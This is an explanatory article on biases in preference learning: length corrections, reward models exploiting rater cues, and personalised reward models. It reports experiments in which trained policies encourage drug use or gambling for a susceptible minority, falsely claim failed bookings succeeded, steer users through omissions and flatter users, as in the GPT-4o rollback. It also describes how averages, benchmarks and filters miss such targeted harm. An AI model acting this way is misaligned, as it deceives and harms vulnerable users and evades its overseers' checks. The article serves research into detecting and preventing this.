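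### Why a fixed test set cannot certify success

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. A correction that works on that set may not work on the different answers the trained policy writes.

Lamparth and colleagues retested the length-correction curve from Huang and colleagues on five reward models. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when each reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, the average strength among those answers rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the four newer reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On school maths problems, the accuracy of one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. In general conversation, the effects on quality were small and went in both directions.

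The method from *One Bias After Another* did better in the same test. It weakened the link between reward and length within prompts for all five reward models in general conversation, and improved length-controlled win rates for four of them. Some of the researchers who ran the test had developed that method, and they used the competing one without tuning it, as its own developers had. An independent comparison would be useful, but this result is no reason to think that every correction fails.

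Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from a fixed test set can always distinguish success from failure. In their proof, each answer has three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them, and the correction removes length. The three are unrelated in the test set.

The proof then imagines four starting models. They differ only in whether their longer answers tend to be more or less confident, and better or worse. When all three numbers have a variance of 1, removing the reward for length changes the trained policy's average on another feature by

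−(correlation between length and that feature) / β

With β = 1, the same correction has four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Only the first row is a clean success. In the second, quality improves but confidence also shifts. In the third, confidence shifts and quality falls. In the last, the correction removes something useful. But the reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score calculated from that test set must also be the same. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of each test answer, because the missing information is about how the starting model writes.

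The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the test set differs from the starting model's own answers. If a developer tests on those answers instead and knows β, she can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Fixed tests are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 with how well it selected among finished answers, and 0.61 with how well it trained a policy. A developer could reasonably use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to confirm that a correction has worked.

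### Measuring the trained policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction improved the trained policy without causing other problems. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Another 12 showed that the policy improved but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. Most of these corrections may well have worked, but the published results don't rule out that some replaced one bias with another.

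The proposed remedy is to compare the answers written by policies trained with and without the correction. A developer can do this with a short training run, or by using the reward model to pick the best of several answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting changes in at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models.

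They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy changes less. Without these figures, a developer might credit the correction for an improvement that came only from weaker training. If quality falls, testing the correction at partial strength shows whether the full correction was too strong or whether any reduction in the reward for length does harm.

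Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring these changes is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The result follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and it assumes that the developer can measure true quality. She can do that for trivia questions, which have known answers. For advice about a bakery, she would need another judge, and a judge that shared the reward model's biases would approve of the same bad answers.

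The evidence that a length penalty causes overconfidence is also narrow. Lamparth and colleagues tested one 3-billion-parameter policy with one reward model and one set of training prompts. They trained only a small set of added weights for 600 steps and capped answers at 256 tokens. A single language model graded the trivia answers. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models would retain facts more reliably and lose less accuracy, or would raise their scores in other ways.

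Measuring several features can only rule out a shift towards another bias among those measured. Wang and colleagues (2026) separately examined the reward model from the length experiment by rewriting answers without changing their length. They tested 17 features and found that the model rewarded 10 that a stronger language model judged to be faults, including made-up quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words. A policy won't necessarily learn to exploit every such flaw, but if it learned to exploit these two, a developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would miss both.

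## What the model learns when the rater writes the prompt

Even if a developer removes every name and identifier from the model's input, the input still contains a cue about the rater whenever the rater also wrote the prompt, as when users click thumbs up or thumbs down. Suppose the woman with the bakery plan opens a new chat, with no stored notes, and types that she signed the lease on Friday, is tired of hearing that the plan is risky and wants to know how to pay for the ovens. Her message doesn't identify her, but it gives a good idea of which answers she will like.

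The reward model can also learn from the rater's writing, because the prompt is part of its input. From a million such conversations, it can learn that people who write one way approve of encouragement and people who write another way approve of figures, even if each person appears in the data only once. It can then predict part of a new user's dᵢ, the personal taste that cancels out when the rater is hidden.

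### How much a person's writing reveals

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what language models can infer from ordinary writing. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes such as age, income and location. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their first three was right up to 95%. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Commercial anonymisation tools often left slang and context like this in place, so the models could still make many of the inferences. The researchers made the answer key by reading the profiles themselves, so the percentages measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been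 wrong.

More recent systems can sometimes identify the actual person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers and gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 of them correctly, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had not tried to hide, so they were easier to identify than most.

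The same team also tried transcripts of scientists talking to an AI interviewer, which are closer to what a chatbot receives. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though the researchers had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them. A policy in training usually has no reason to search the web for a user's name, but it can target users without their names if it can tell those who reward flattery from those who don't.

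Other researchers have looked for information about the user inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users stated a demographic detail at the start of a conversation, and probes on a Llama model still recovered it at the end with over 90% accuracy. On OLMo, another open model, accuracy for the user's age group fell to 67%. So some models keep such details available for later answers better than others.

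*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that trained separate reward heads for length and quality. In that experiment, probes recovered a user's age, gender, education and social status with 94–98% accuracy, which Chen's team took as evidence that the model forms a picture of its user. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters in the user's messages did about as well, at 91–98%, so the probes' high accuracy can't show that the model forms such a picture.

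The more important fact for targeting is that the wording alone contained the information. That result should also be treated with caution, because language models played the users and may have exaggerated the differences between them. The word-counting classifier's accuracy fell to 76–90% when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's. None of this work measured how a person will rate an answer, which is the trait that matters most here.

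### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find that trait. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on single answers marked good or bad, making answers like the good ones more likely and answers like the bad ones less likely. They ran it in rounds, with new conversations each time.

Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. To imitate the clicks that a real company might collect, the researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings, and no opening came up twice, so the policy couldn't succeed by memorising them. The openings covered four settings:

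| Setting | The user's situation | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | encourage the habit |
| Booking help | wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | is unsure whether to try something risky | leave out the drawbacks |
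| Political questions | reveals a political opinion while asking a question | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first experiments, all the users rewarded harmful answers, so the policy could earn reward without telling them apart. The booking result is a clear case of a shared bias, because no user could see the tool fail and the lie worked on everyone. But in therapy talk, many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth to support for a habit they know is hurting them. So Williams and colleagues used this setting to test what happens when only some users reward harmful answers.

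### When 2% of users reward harmful answers

In these runs, each conversation began with notes about the user. The notes suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that other users made their own decisions. The simulated ratings differed accordingly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were even smaller.

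In one comparison from a run with 10% susceptible users, the policy gave opposite advice on the same message depending on how the notes described the user. A man who had been off methamphetamine for three days wrote that he could barely stay awake at work and was thinking of taking a little more. The policy told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but urged him not to and suggested exercise when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family.

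The way the researchers turned ratings into clicks may have increased the minority's influence. The top sixteenth is 6.25% of conversations. If every susceptible user's conversation landed there, 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples. That is an upper limit for selection across a whole round, and the actual share could have been much lower. Real feedback can have a similar effect, since people with strong reactions are probably more likely to click.

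### Cues that don't mention gullibility

A note that calls someone gullible is an unusually blunt cue. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues replaced it with fainter ones, this time with half of the users susceptible:

| What separated susceptible users from the rest | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes that mentioned red things for susceptible users and blue things for others | learned faster than with notes about gullibility |
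| No notes, but an opening message that made the difference fairly clear | also learned faster |
| No notes, and an opening message that gave little away | hard to learn from one message, but easy with two turns |
| Identical openings | harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |

The colour test shows that a cue only has to correlate with the ratings, whether or not it describes a weakness. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed training, because a safety-trained model may take extra care with someone described that way. Deleting such words from the input could therefore make the model less cautious while leaving it other ways to recognise the same people.

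The two tests without notes and without clear openings are closer to ordinary chat, and in them the user's reply to the first answer became the cue. A developer can't hide a rater who is chatting with the model, because each new message reveals a little more about how she reacts.

The result with identical openings also shows why the share of susceptible users matters. Suppose the policy kept the same error rates in a population of 1,000 users, of whom 20 were susceptible. It would give harmful answers to 15 of those 20 and to 196 of the other 980, so only 7% of its harmful answers would reach someone who rewards them. If ordinary users dislike such answers about as much as susceptible users like them, the policy would gain reward overall from these answers if half of users were susceptible, but lose far more than it gained if only 2% were. Training would then favour more caution, in line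 with the threshold for when a cue is worth using. The appendix therefore doesn't show that a policy could find a 2% minority from faint cues, since the 2% result depended on the explicit notes.

### Why averages miss targeted harm

If harm is confined to 2% of users, it can raise the share of harmful conversations by at most 2 percentage points, which is difficult to detect with an imperfect measure. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and a developer checks 1,000 conversations from before training and 1,000 from after. Chance alone will typically change the difference between the two flagged shares by about a percentage point, so even the largest possible effect would be barely detectable.

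Average satisfaction would be no more useful as a warning, because it would rise slightly, as it did in the 50-rater example with a perfect cue.

A benchmark can miss the change entirely. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two sets of questions about sycophancy and one about toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user says he likes it. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training rewarded harmful answers. In the 2% condition, the differences from the original model disappeared. The test questions contained nothing like the notes on a susceptible user, so the model had no cue to behave differently.

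A developer who has the training conversations can search the positive examples instead of reading conversations at random. A random search would take about 150 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one from the 2%. If those conversations really did make up 32% of the positive examples, reading eight positive examples would give about the same chance. The developer could also repeat the same request with different descriptions of the user, as in the methamphetamine comparison, and see whether the advice changes.

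Both approaches rely on a judge that can recognise harm. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini did this quite well in therapy talk and political questions, where the harmful answers were blatant. It did much worse with booking help and advice on risky actions, where the policy influenced users through omissions and gentle discouragement.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the behaviour. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public sets of comparisons in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful answer. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix, but it did improve the scores on the benchmarks. A developer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

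This fits the earlier account of cues. Safety examples train the policy to behave well on the inputs they contain. If few of those inputs resemble a susceptible user asking for approval, the examples do little to change the behaviour that the ratings have tied to that cue. The experiments don't establish that this was the reason, though, and safety examples written for susceptible users might work better.

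The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers gave it a general instruction in one version and a list of principles in another. In a third, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed any conversation that scored above 2. In the last, they used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best everywhere, and combining the advantages of different versions didn't seem to help.

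In booking help, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The policy instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The judge could see the tool's error message and had been told that hiding errors was deception, yet it failed to filter out these conversations. A user would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never learn that the weather wasn't the reason for the advice.

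In therapy talk and political questions, the veto failed in a different way. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations and left much milder ones, but the policy still learned from these borderline examples to be consistently harmful. A filter can therefore classify every conversation correctly by its own standard and still leave a pattern in the data that trains the policy to violate that standard.

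### Annotators who chat with the model

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, except when the annotators judge their own conversations. They give the example of the crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's 2022 preference data.

Those workers are more worrying than the exception alone suggests, because a few of them supplied most of the data. If each of those few supplied 4%, one who liked praise would fall below the 1 in 11 threshold as long as the model couldn't tell which messages were hers. But a habit of wording 2.4 times as common in her messages as in other people's would be enough to reach it. Such a habit seems easy for a model to pick up, since a small language model could already recognise the most prolific writers of test questions in 2019. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's model did so, and the workers may not have differed much in what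 they rewarded.

### What the simulation leaves uncertain

The main doubt about these experiments is whether real people would give such ratings. In the therapy conversations, the simulated users reliably rewarded encouragement. In the risky-action setting, the researchers arranged for users who took the risk to have a good experience and rate the chatbot higher, which they admit is unrealistic. They argue that their results hold even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. This is a reasonable argument that targeting can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does.

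The built-in cues also made the task easier for the policy to learn. In the 2% runs, the notes separated the two groups cleanly, whereas a real user may welcome flattery about her business and resent it about her health. Real ratings are noisier too, and a rare pattern takes longer to learn from noisy data.

Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in three Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those tests didn't repeat the 2% condition. A larger model could be better at both resisting harmful requests and telling users apart. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. The researchers attribute this to a weak training method and expect longer conversations to become more dangerous as methods improve.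 They also expect separate model weights for each user to make the problem worse, but they tested neither prediction.

### Feedback from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from its actual users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to an answer. The reward model predicts the chance of a heart from the answer, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, so it has access to the kind of cue this section describes. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on this reward and on rewards for helpfulness and safety.

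In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them from users than the baseline did, or roughly 1.3 per thousand messages instead of 1. The company's internal helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The reported changes are mostly general. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The policy seems to exploit something users have in common, as we would expect from the earlier account of shared bias.

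Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. One explanation is that the model became equally cheerful everywhere and people in these conversations liked the cheerfulness more. Another is that it learned to be especially affectionate with people who seemed to want affection. Han and colleagues didn't compare how the model answered different users with the same request, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

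The best evidence on the harmful end of the range comes from Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations, without reading them, for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or make value-laden decisions for her. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. If harm were confined to that group, it would move an average by at most a third of a point.

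The researchers, several of whom worked at Anthropic, also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations flagged as moderately or severely risky received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were lower than average when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, but higher when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the problem.

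So the minority that Williams and colleagues had to assume probably exists in some form, since some real users approve of conversations that may harm them. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The comparison also doesn't show that Claude had learned to treat these users differently, because a user who gets a complete script for a breakup message may simply have asked for one.

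A company's reward model also won't necessarily reproduce the users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues took a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Stronger selection changed the share of risky answers little. The preference model didn't favour risky answers as users seemed to, but it did little to screen them out.

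### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on user feedback seems to have been of the general kind. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes combined in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a different use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early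 assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

Several details suggest that the model flattered users generally. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the update as an adjustment to the default personality, which served 500 million people a week. Before release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and there is no reason to think that they resembled the users most open to flattery. If the model had flattered only a small group, testers would have been unlikely to see it.

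The content of the flattery varied with the user, since a model that fuels anger has to respond to whatever the person is angry about, but a policy that agrees with everyone still follows the same rule for everyone. Targeting would mean that the model had learned to agree with people who reward agreement and to correct people who reward correction. The only hint of this is OpenAI's remark that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither post compares how the model treated different users, so some targeting could have existed alongside the general flattery.

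Even this general change passed OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a small trial liked the new model, so the company released it despite the testers' doubts. Training had partly rewarded approval, so a trial that measured approval was poorly suited to finding the fault. Staff monitoring early use recognised the problem within two days of the full release. If the same behaviour had reached only 2% of users, it would have affected about 10 million people a week, while almost everyone else, including most testers, would have seen a normal chatbot.

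OpenAI has since said it is adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. If every question is worded in the same neutral voice, the tests could catch another update like this one, but they would probably miss a model that flatters only certain people. To detect such a model, the company would have to word each question as many different users would, including people who plainly want approval, and compare the model's advice.

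## Rater identifiers and personalised reward models

In the cases so far, the policy picked up clues about a rater from her wording or from notes about her in the input. Researchers have also built systems that supply such clues on purpose. A personalised reward model takes a rater's identity or profile as an input, along with the prompt and the answer. Training with it can teach the policy to give people answers that suit them, but it can also reward the policy for exploiting one person's weaknesses.

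Write r(x, y, eᵢ) for the score that such a model predicts for rater i, where eᵢ is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents her. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(rater i prefers y to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y, eᵢ) − r(x, y′, eᵢ))

An ordinary reward model has to use the same gap for the 60 raters who chose the long bakery answer and the 40 who chose the short one. A personalised model can learn a positive gap for the 60 and a negative gap for the 40.

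### Where the rater's vector comes from

The simplest source is a table with one row per rater. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds each row by adding a personal offset to a vector shared by everyone, eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ. Training adjusts these vectors together with the language model, which receives the rater's vector before the prompt as if it were a few extra words. For a newcomer, the model uses e₀ alone and gives roughly the answers that ordinary training would have produced. For large populations, a variant describes each person as a weighted mix of 10 or 100 typical raters.

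To test the method, Li and colleagues took the ten most prolific annotators of a set of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote longer summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success because an empty summary is the best possible answer under the simulated rule. The result is also unusually clear evidence that an identifier lets a model target individual raters. A real person who picks the shorter of two summaries seldom wants an empty one, so training can exaggerate a personal preference well beyond what the rater's choices showed.

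Results on real preferences are less dramatic. Li and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. GPT-4o simulated each user and compared the personalised models with an ordinary model given the same written descriptions of the users. The personalised models won 62–66% of 76 comparisons, but a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50%. A version that used only the identifiers won 65% of 256 comparisons.

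Developers can instead give each user some weights of her own. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) points out that a separate model trained on each person's few comparisons overfits, learning accidental features of those comparisons. It therefore trains a shared starting point that a developer can adapt to each user with a little further training.

### Inferring a rater from a few choices

A table of raters has no personal row for someone who has never rated anything. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead infer a rater's vector from a handful of that person's choices. Their method needs no names or demographic details, but the developer must know which choices came from the same person.

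A network called the encoder reads several of a user's comparisons, including which answer she chose in each. It outputs a probability distribution over a vector z, which plays the part of eᵢ. It gives a distribution because a few choices leave some doubt about what she likes. The reward model then draws a z from that distribution and uses it to score the two answers in another of her comparisons. If y is the answer she chose and y′ the one she rejected, training maximises the average of

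log σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)) − KL(q(z | her choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions of the rater's choice. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed distribution that is the same for every rater, so the term penalises the encoder for moving z away from that common starting point. The encoder therefore learns to keep the information that helps predict a rater's choices, which makes z a nearly ideal cue for targeting.

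To train the policy, the developer draws many values of z from p, puts each one into the policy's input and rewards the answer with r(x, y, z). A new user later answers a few survey questions, the encoder turns her choices into a z, and the policy uses it to answer her. In simulated tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the scores could vary widely with z, which made the policy hard to train. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to the alternatives, so all users' rewards lie between 0 and 1.

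For language models, they measured how accurately the reward model predicted simulated users' choices:

| Test | Ordinary reward model | With z |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings of pets, only where users disagree (GPT-2) | 63% | 100% |
| Two kinds of user, who value helpfulness or honesty (GPT-2) | 50% | 75% |
| The same two kinds of user (Llama-2, 7 billion parameters) | 47% | 76% |
| Four kinds of user (GPT-2) | 53% | 61% |

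The contrast is partly due to the test design. In the tests with two and four kinds of user, Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which everyone agreed, so an ordinary reward model had little to learn. They trained personalised policies only in simulated mazes and robot tasks, so these figures don't show how a chatbot would use z.

### Whether the model uses what it knows

A reward model can receive information about a rater and ignore it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this by reversing every choice a user had made, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the pet rankings, the average z also reversed its sign, as it should. With an 8-billion-parameter model, z hardly changed, and the model had gone back to using one reward for everybody.

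Kim and Kim suggest that a strong reward model can fit the data from the prompt and answer alone, especially when choices are few and noisy. As a remedy, they train the encoder to produce opposite vectors for opposite choices, and they report less collapse and better predictions.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same failure in reward models that read a user's past comparisons as text. Reversing the labels on those comparisons barely changed the scores. The proposed fix updates a small set of user-specific weights as the model reads the comparisons. A developer could also use label reversal as a safety check. If the scores don't change, the user's recorded choices give the policy little reason to target that user.

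Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, make the problem smaller by assuming that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same base rewards:

r(x, y, i) = wᵢ₁r₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂r₂(x, y) + …

The system then needs to estimate only a few weights for each person, and ten of that person's responses are enough. In a human evaluation, the personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is good evidence that people liked the personalised answers more, but a win rate measures approval, so it would also rise if the method had learned to flatter each person.

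### When an identifier rewards targeting

The reward model and the policy can each have access to the rater's identity or not, which gives four combinations. Suppose 60 of 100 raters score the long bakery answer one point above the short one, and the other 40 score it one point below. The starting model gives the two answers equal probability, β is 0.5, and the prompt contains no other clue to the rater. The trained policy then gives the long answer this often:

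| Reward model has the identifier | Policy has the identifier | To the 60 | To the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 59% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 59% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 88% | 12% |

Training rewards targeting only when both the policy and the reward model have the rater identifier. If only the policy has it, the policy can distinguish the two groups but gets no extra reward for treating them differently, and if only the reward model has it, the policy is back to maximising the average score.

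Williams and colleagues created this last combination without identifiers or a reward model. Their simulated users rated their own conversations, and the policy's input included notes about each user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training with the same combination, because it takes account of both a user's long-term history and her reaction to each answer. The method of Li and colleagues has it too. It uses a form of Direct Preference Optimization in which the policy serves as its own reward model, so both receive the identifier.

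A developer who gives rater identifiers to the reward model but not to the policy can average over the raters before training the policy. One option is to average the gaps between the rewards the model predicts for two answers. But if a rater always picks the flattering answer, the Bradley–Terry formula fits her choices best with an infinite gap, even if her preference is mild. If fitting stops at a gap of 10, she counts as much as the rater with an extreme love of praise in the 50-rater example, and the averaged gaps can teach the policy to flatter everyone. Averaging the predicted chances that each answer wins limits each rater's influence, as the Borda count does.

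Keeping the identifier out of the policy is also not enough if the company uses a personalised reward model after training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that such a model can select the best of several answers at inference time. If a policy praises the user's instincts in 2% of its answers, 16 samples contain at least one such answer 28% of the time. A reward model fitted to a user who likes praise will pick that answer, so the system treats users differently even though the policy treats them all alike.

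### A taste and a weakness can look the same

A rater's choices reveal both what she wants and what fools her, and her rater-specific taste, dᵢ, can include either. The case for personalisation assumes that her choices reveal what she wants.

Suppose a user compares two answers about her bakery plan. One agrees with her and deserves 2 points for accuracy, while the other corrects her and deserves 2.5. She chooses between them as if the agreeing answer had one extra point. She may judge accuracy correctly but value encouragement at one point, or she may care only about accuracy and overrate the first answer's accuracy by a point because it agrees with her.

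| | Values agreement | Is misled by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Score she acts on, agreeing answer | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Score she acts on, correcting answer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that she picks the agreeing answer | 62% | 62% |
| Lead of the agreeing answer in the fitted reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of the agreeing answer by her own values | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two explanations predict the same choices, so they lead to the same fitted reward. If v is the value she puts on agreement and m is the amount by which it misleads her, her choices determine only v + m. More choices of the same kind would estimate that sum more precisely but wouldn't separate v from m, and neither would recording her identity. If she is being misled, recording her identity makes the result worse, because a personalised reward model preserves her mistake and lets the policy exploit it, whereas a pool of raters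 who didn't share her weakness would have outvoted her.

The problem is not specific to language models. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that a person's behaviour results from her goals and her way of choosing, and that behaviour alone can't reveal either one if she may be irrational. An observer who knew exactly how her choices depart from her goals could infer the goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour is not enough to identify them.

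Extra assumptions about how people make mistakes can narrow the possible explanations of their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) modelled people who might hold false beliefs or give too much weight to the near future, and estimated their preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements around a simple grid. Even so, more than one explanation often fitted when only a few actions were observed. A developer would also have to specify the possible mistakes in advance, which is much harder for advice about a business than for movement across a grid.

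Having someone check both answers and mark the errors before the user chooses could separate v from m. If the user values agreement, she should still pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If agreement had been misleading her and the marks fully correct that, the rate should fall to 38%. Marking errors takes expert time, and for many personal questions no one can do it with confidence.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in human preference data, labels favouring validation were often concentrated in cases where agreement was appropriate. A developer who treated every such label as a mistake would throw away legitimate preferences. The study also found that giving models a matching user profile, or a conversation that revealed the user's character, increased inappropriate agreement. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown. According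 to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), it is also unclear how much personalised training adds to sycophancy compared with other ways of personalising a model.

### Letting minority tastes count

The best argument for identifiers is that a single reward serves minorities badly. Someone who uses a screen reader may want plain sentences where most people want tables, and training shouldn't average away that preference as if it were a mistake. Li and colleagues prove that when a majority and a minority differ, the pooled preference is further from the minority's than from the majority's, and that its distance from the minority's grows with the majority's share. If 70% of raters always choose the longer answer and 30% always choose the shorter, the pooled estimate gives every rater a 70% chance of choosing the longer one. This is wrong by 30 percentage points for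 the majority and 70 for the minority. With a 90/10 split, the errors are 10 and 90 points.

A developer might keep much of this benefit by personalising only some features. If the reward has several parts, as in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, she could vary the weights for length and formality between users and keep the weight for agreement the same for everyone. The parts would have to match those features, and parts learned from data may mix them together. A user could also state that she wants short answers, which avoids guessing but covers only the preferences she can put into words.

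### Estimating a rater's bias and subtracting it

Identifiers can also help a developer to remove biases. In BA-DPO, the method from September 2026 introduced earlier, Ferrara and colleagues ask the developer to declare an attribute that shouldn't affect the rating, such as a name in the signature. Let g be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and let θₖ be annotator k's bias towards it. Then

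P(annotator k prefers y to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + θₖ · (g(y) − g(y′)))

Training estimates θₖ alongside the policy but never includes it in the policy's input. The judgement model therefore has the rater identifier and the policy does not, even without a separate reward model.

The bias term changes how much the policy learns from each vote. Suppose the policy's implied reward is the same for both answers and the annotator's bias is 1. If she picks the answer with the attribute, the update has a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 without the bias term, because her bias already explains part of her choice. If she picks the answer without the attribute, the weight rises to 0.73.

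In the experiments with simulated annotators, the starting models signed about half of their answers with names associated with women, and about half with names associated with Black people. Annotators on average favoured both kinds of name. Ordinary DPO raised both shares to 96–99%, and BA-DPO undid 81–95% of the increase.

The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 usable judgements by 227 real annotators. They declared length as the attribute and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. Such answers won 73% of the time. DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer and an 8-billion-parameter model's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase.

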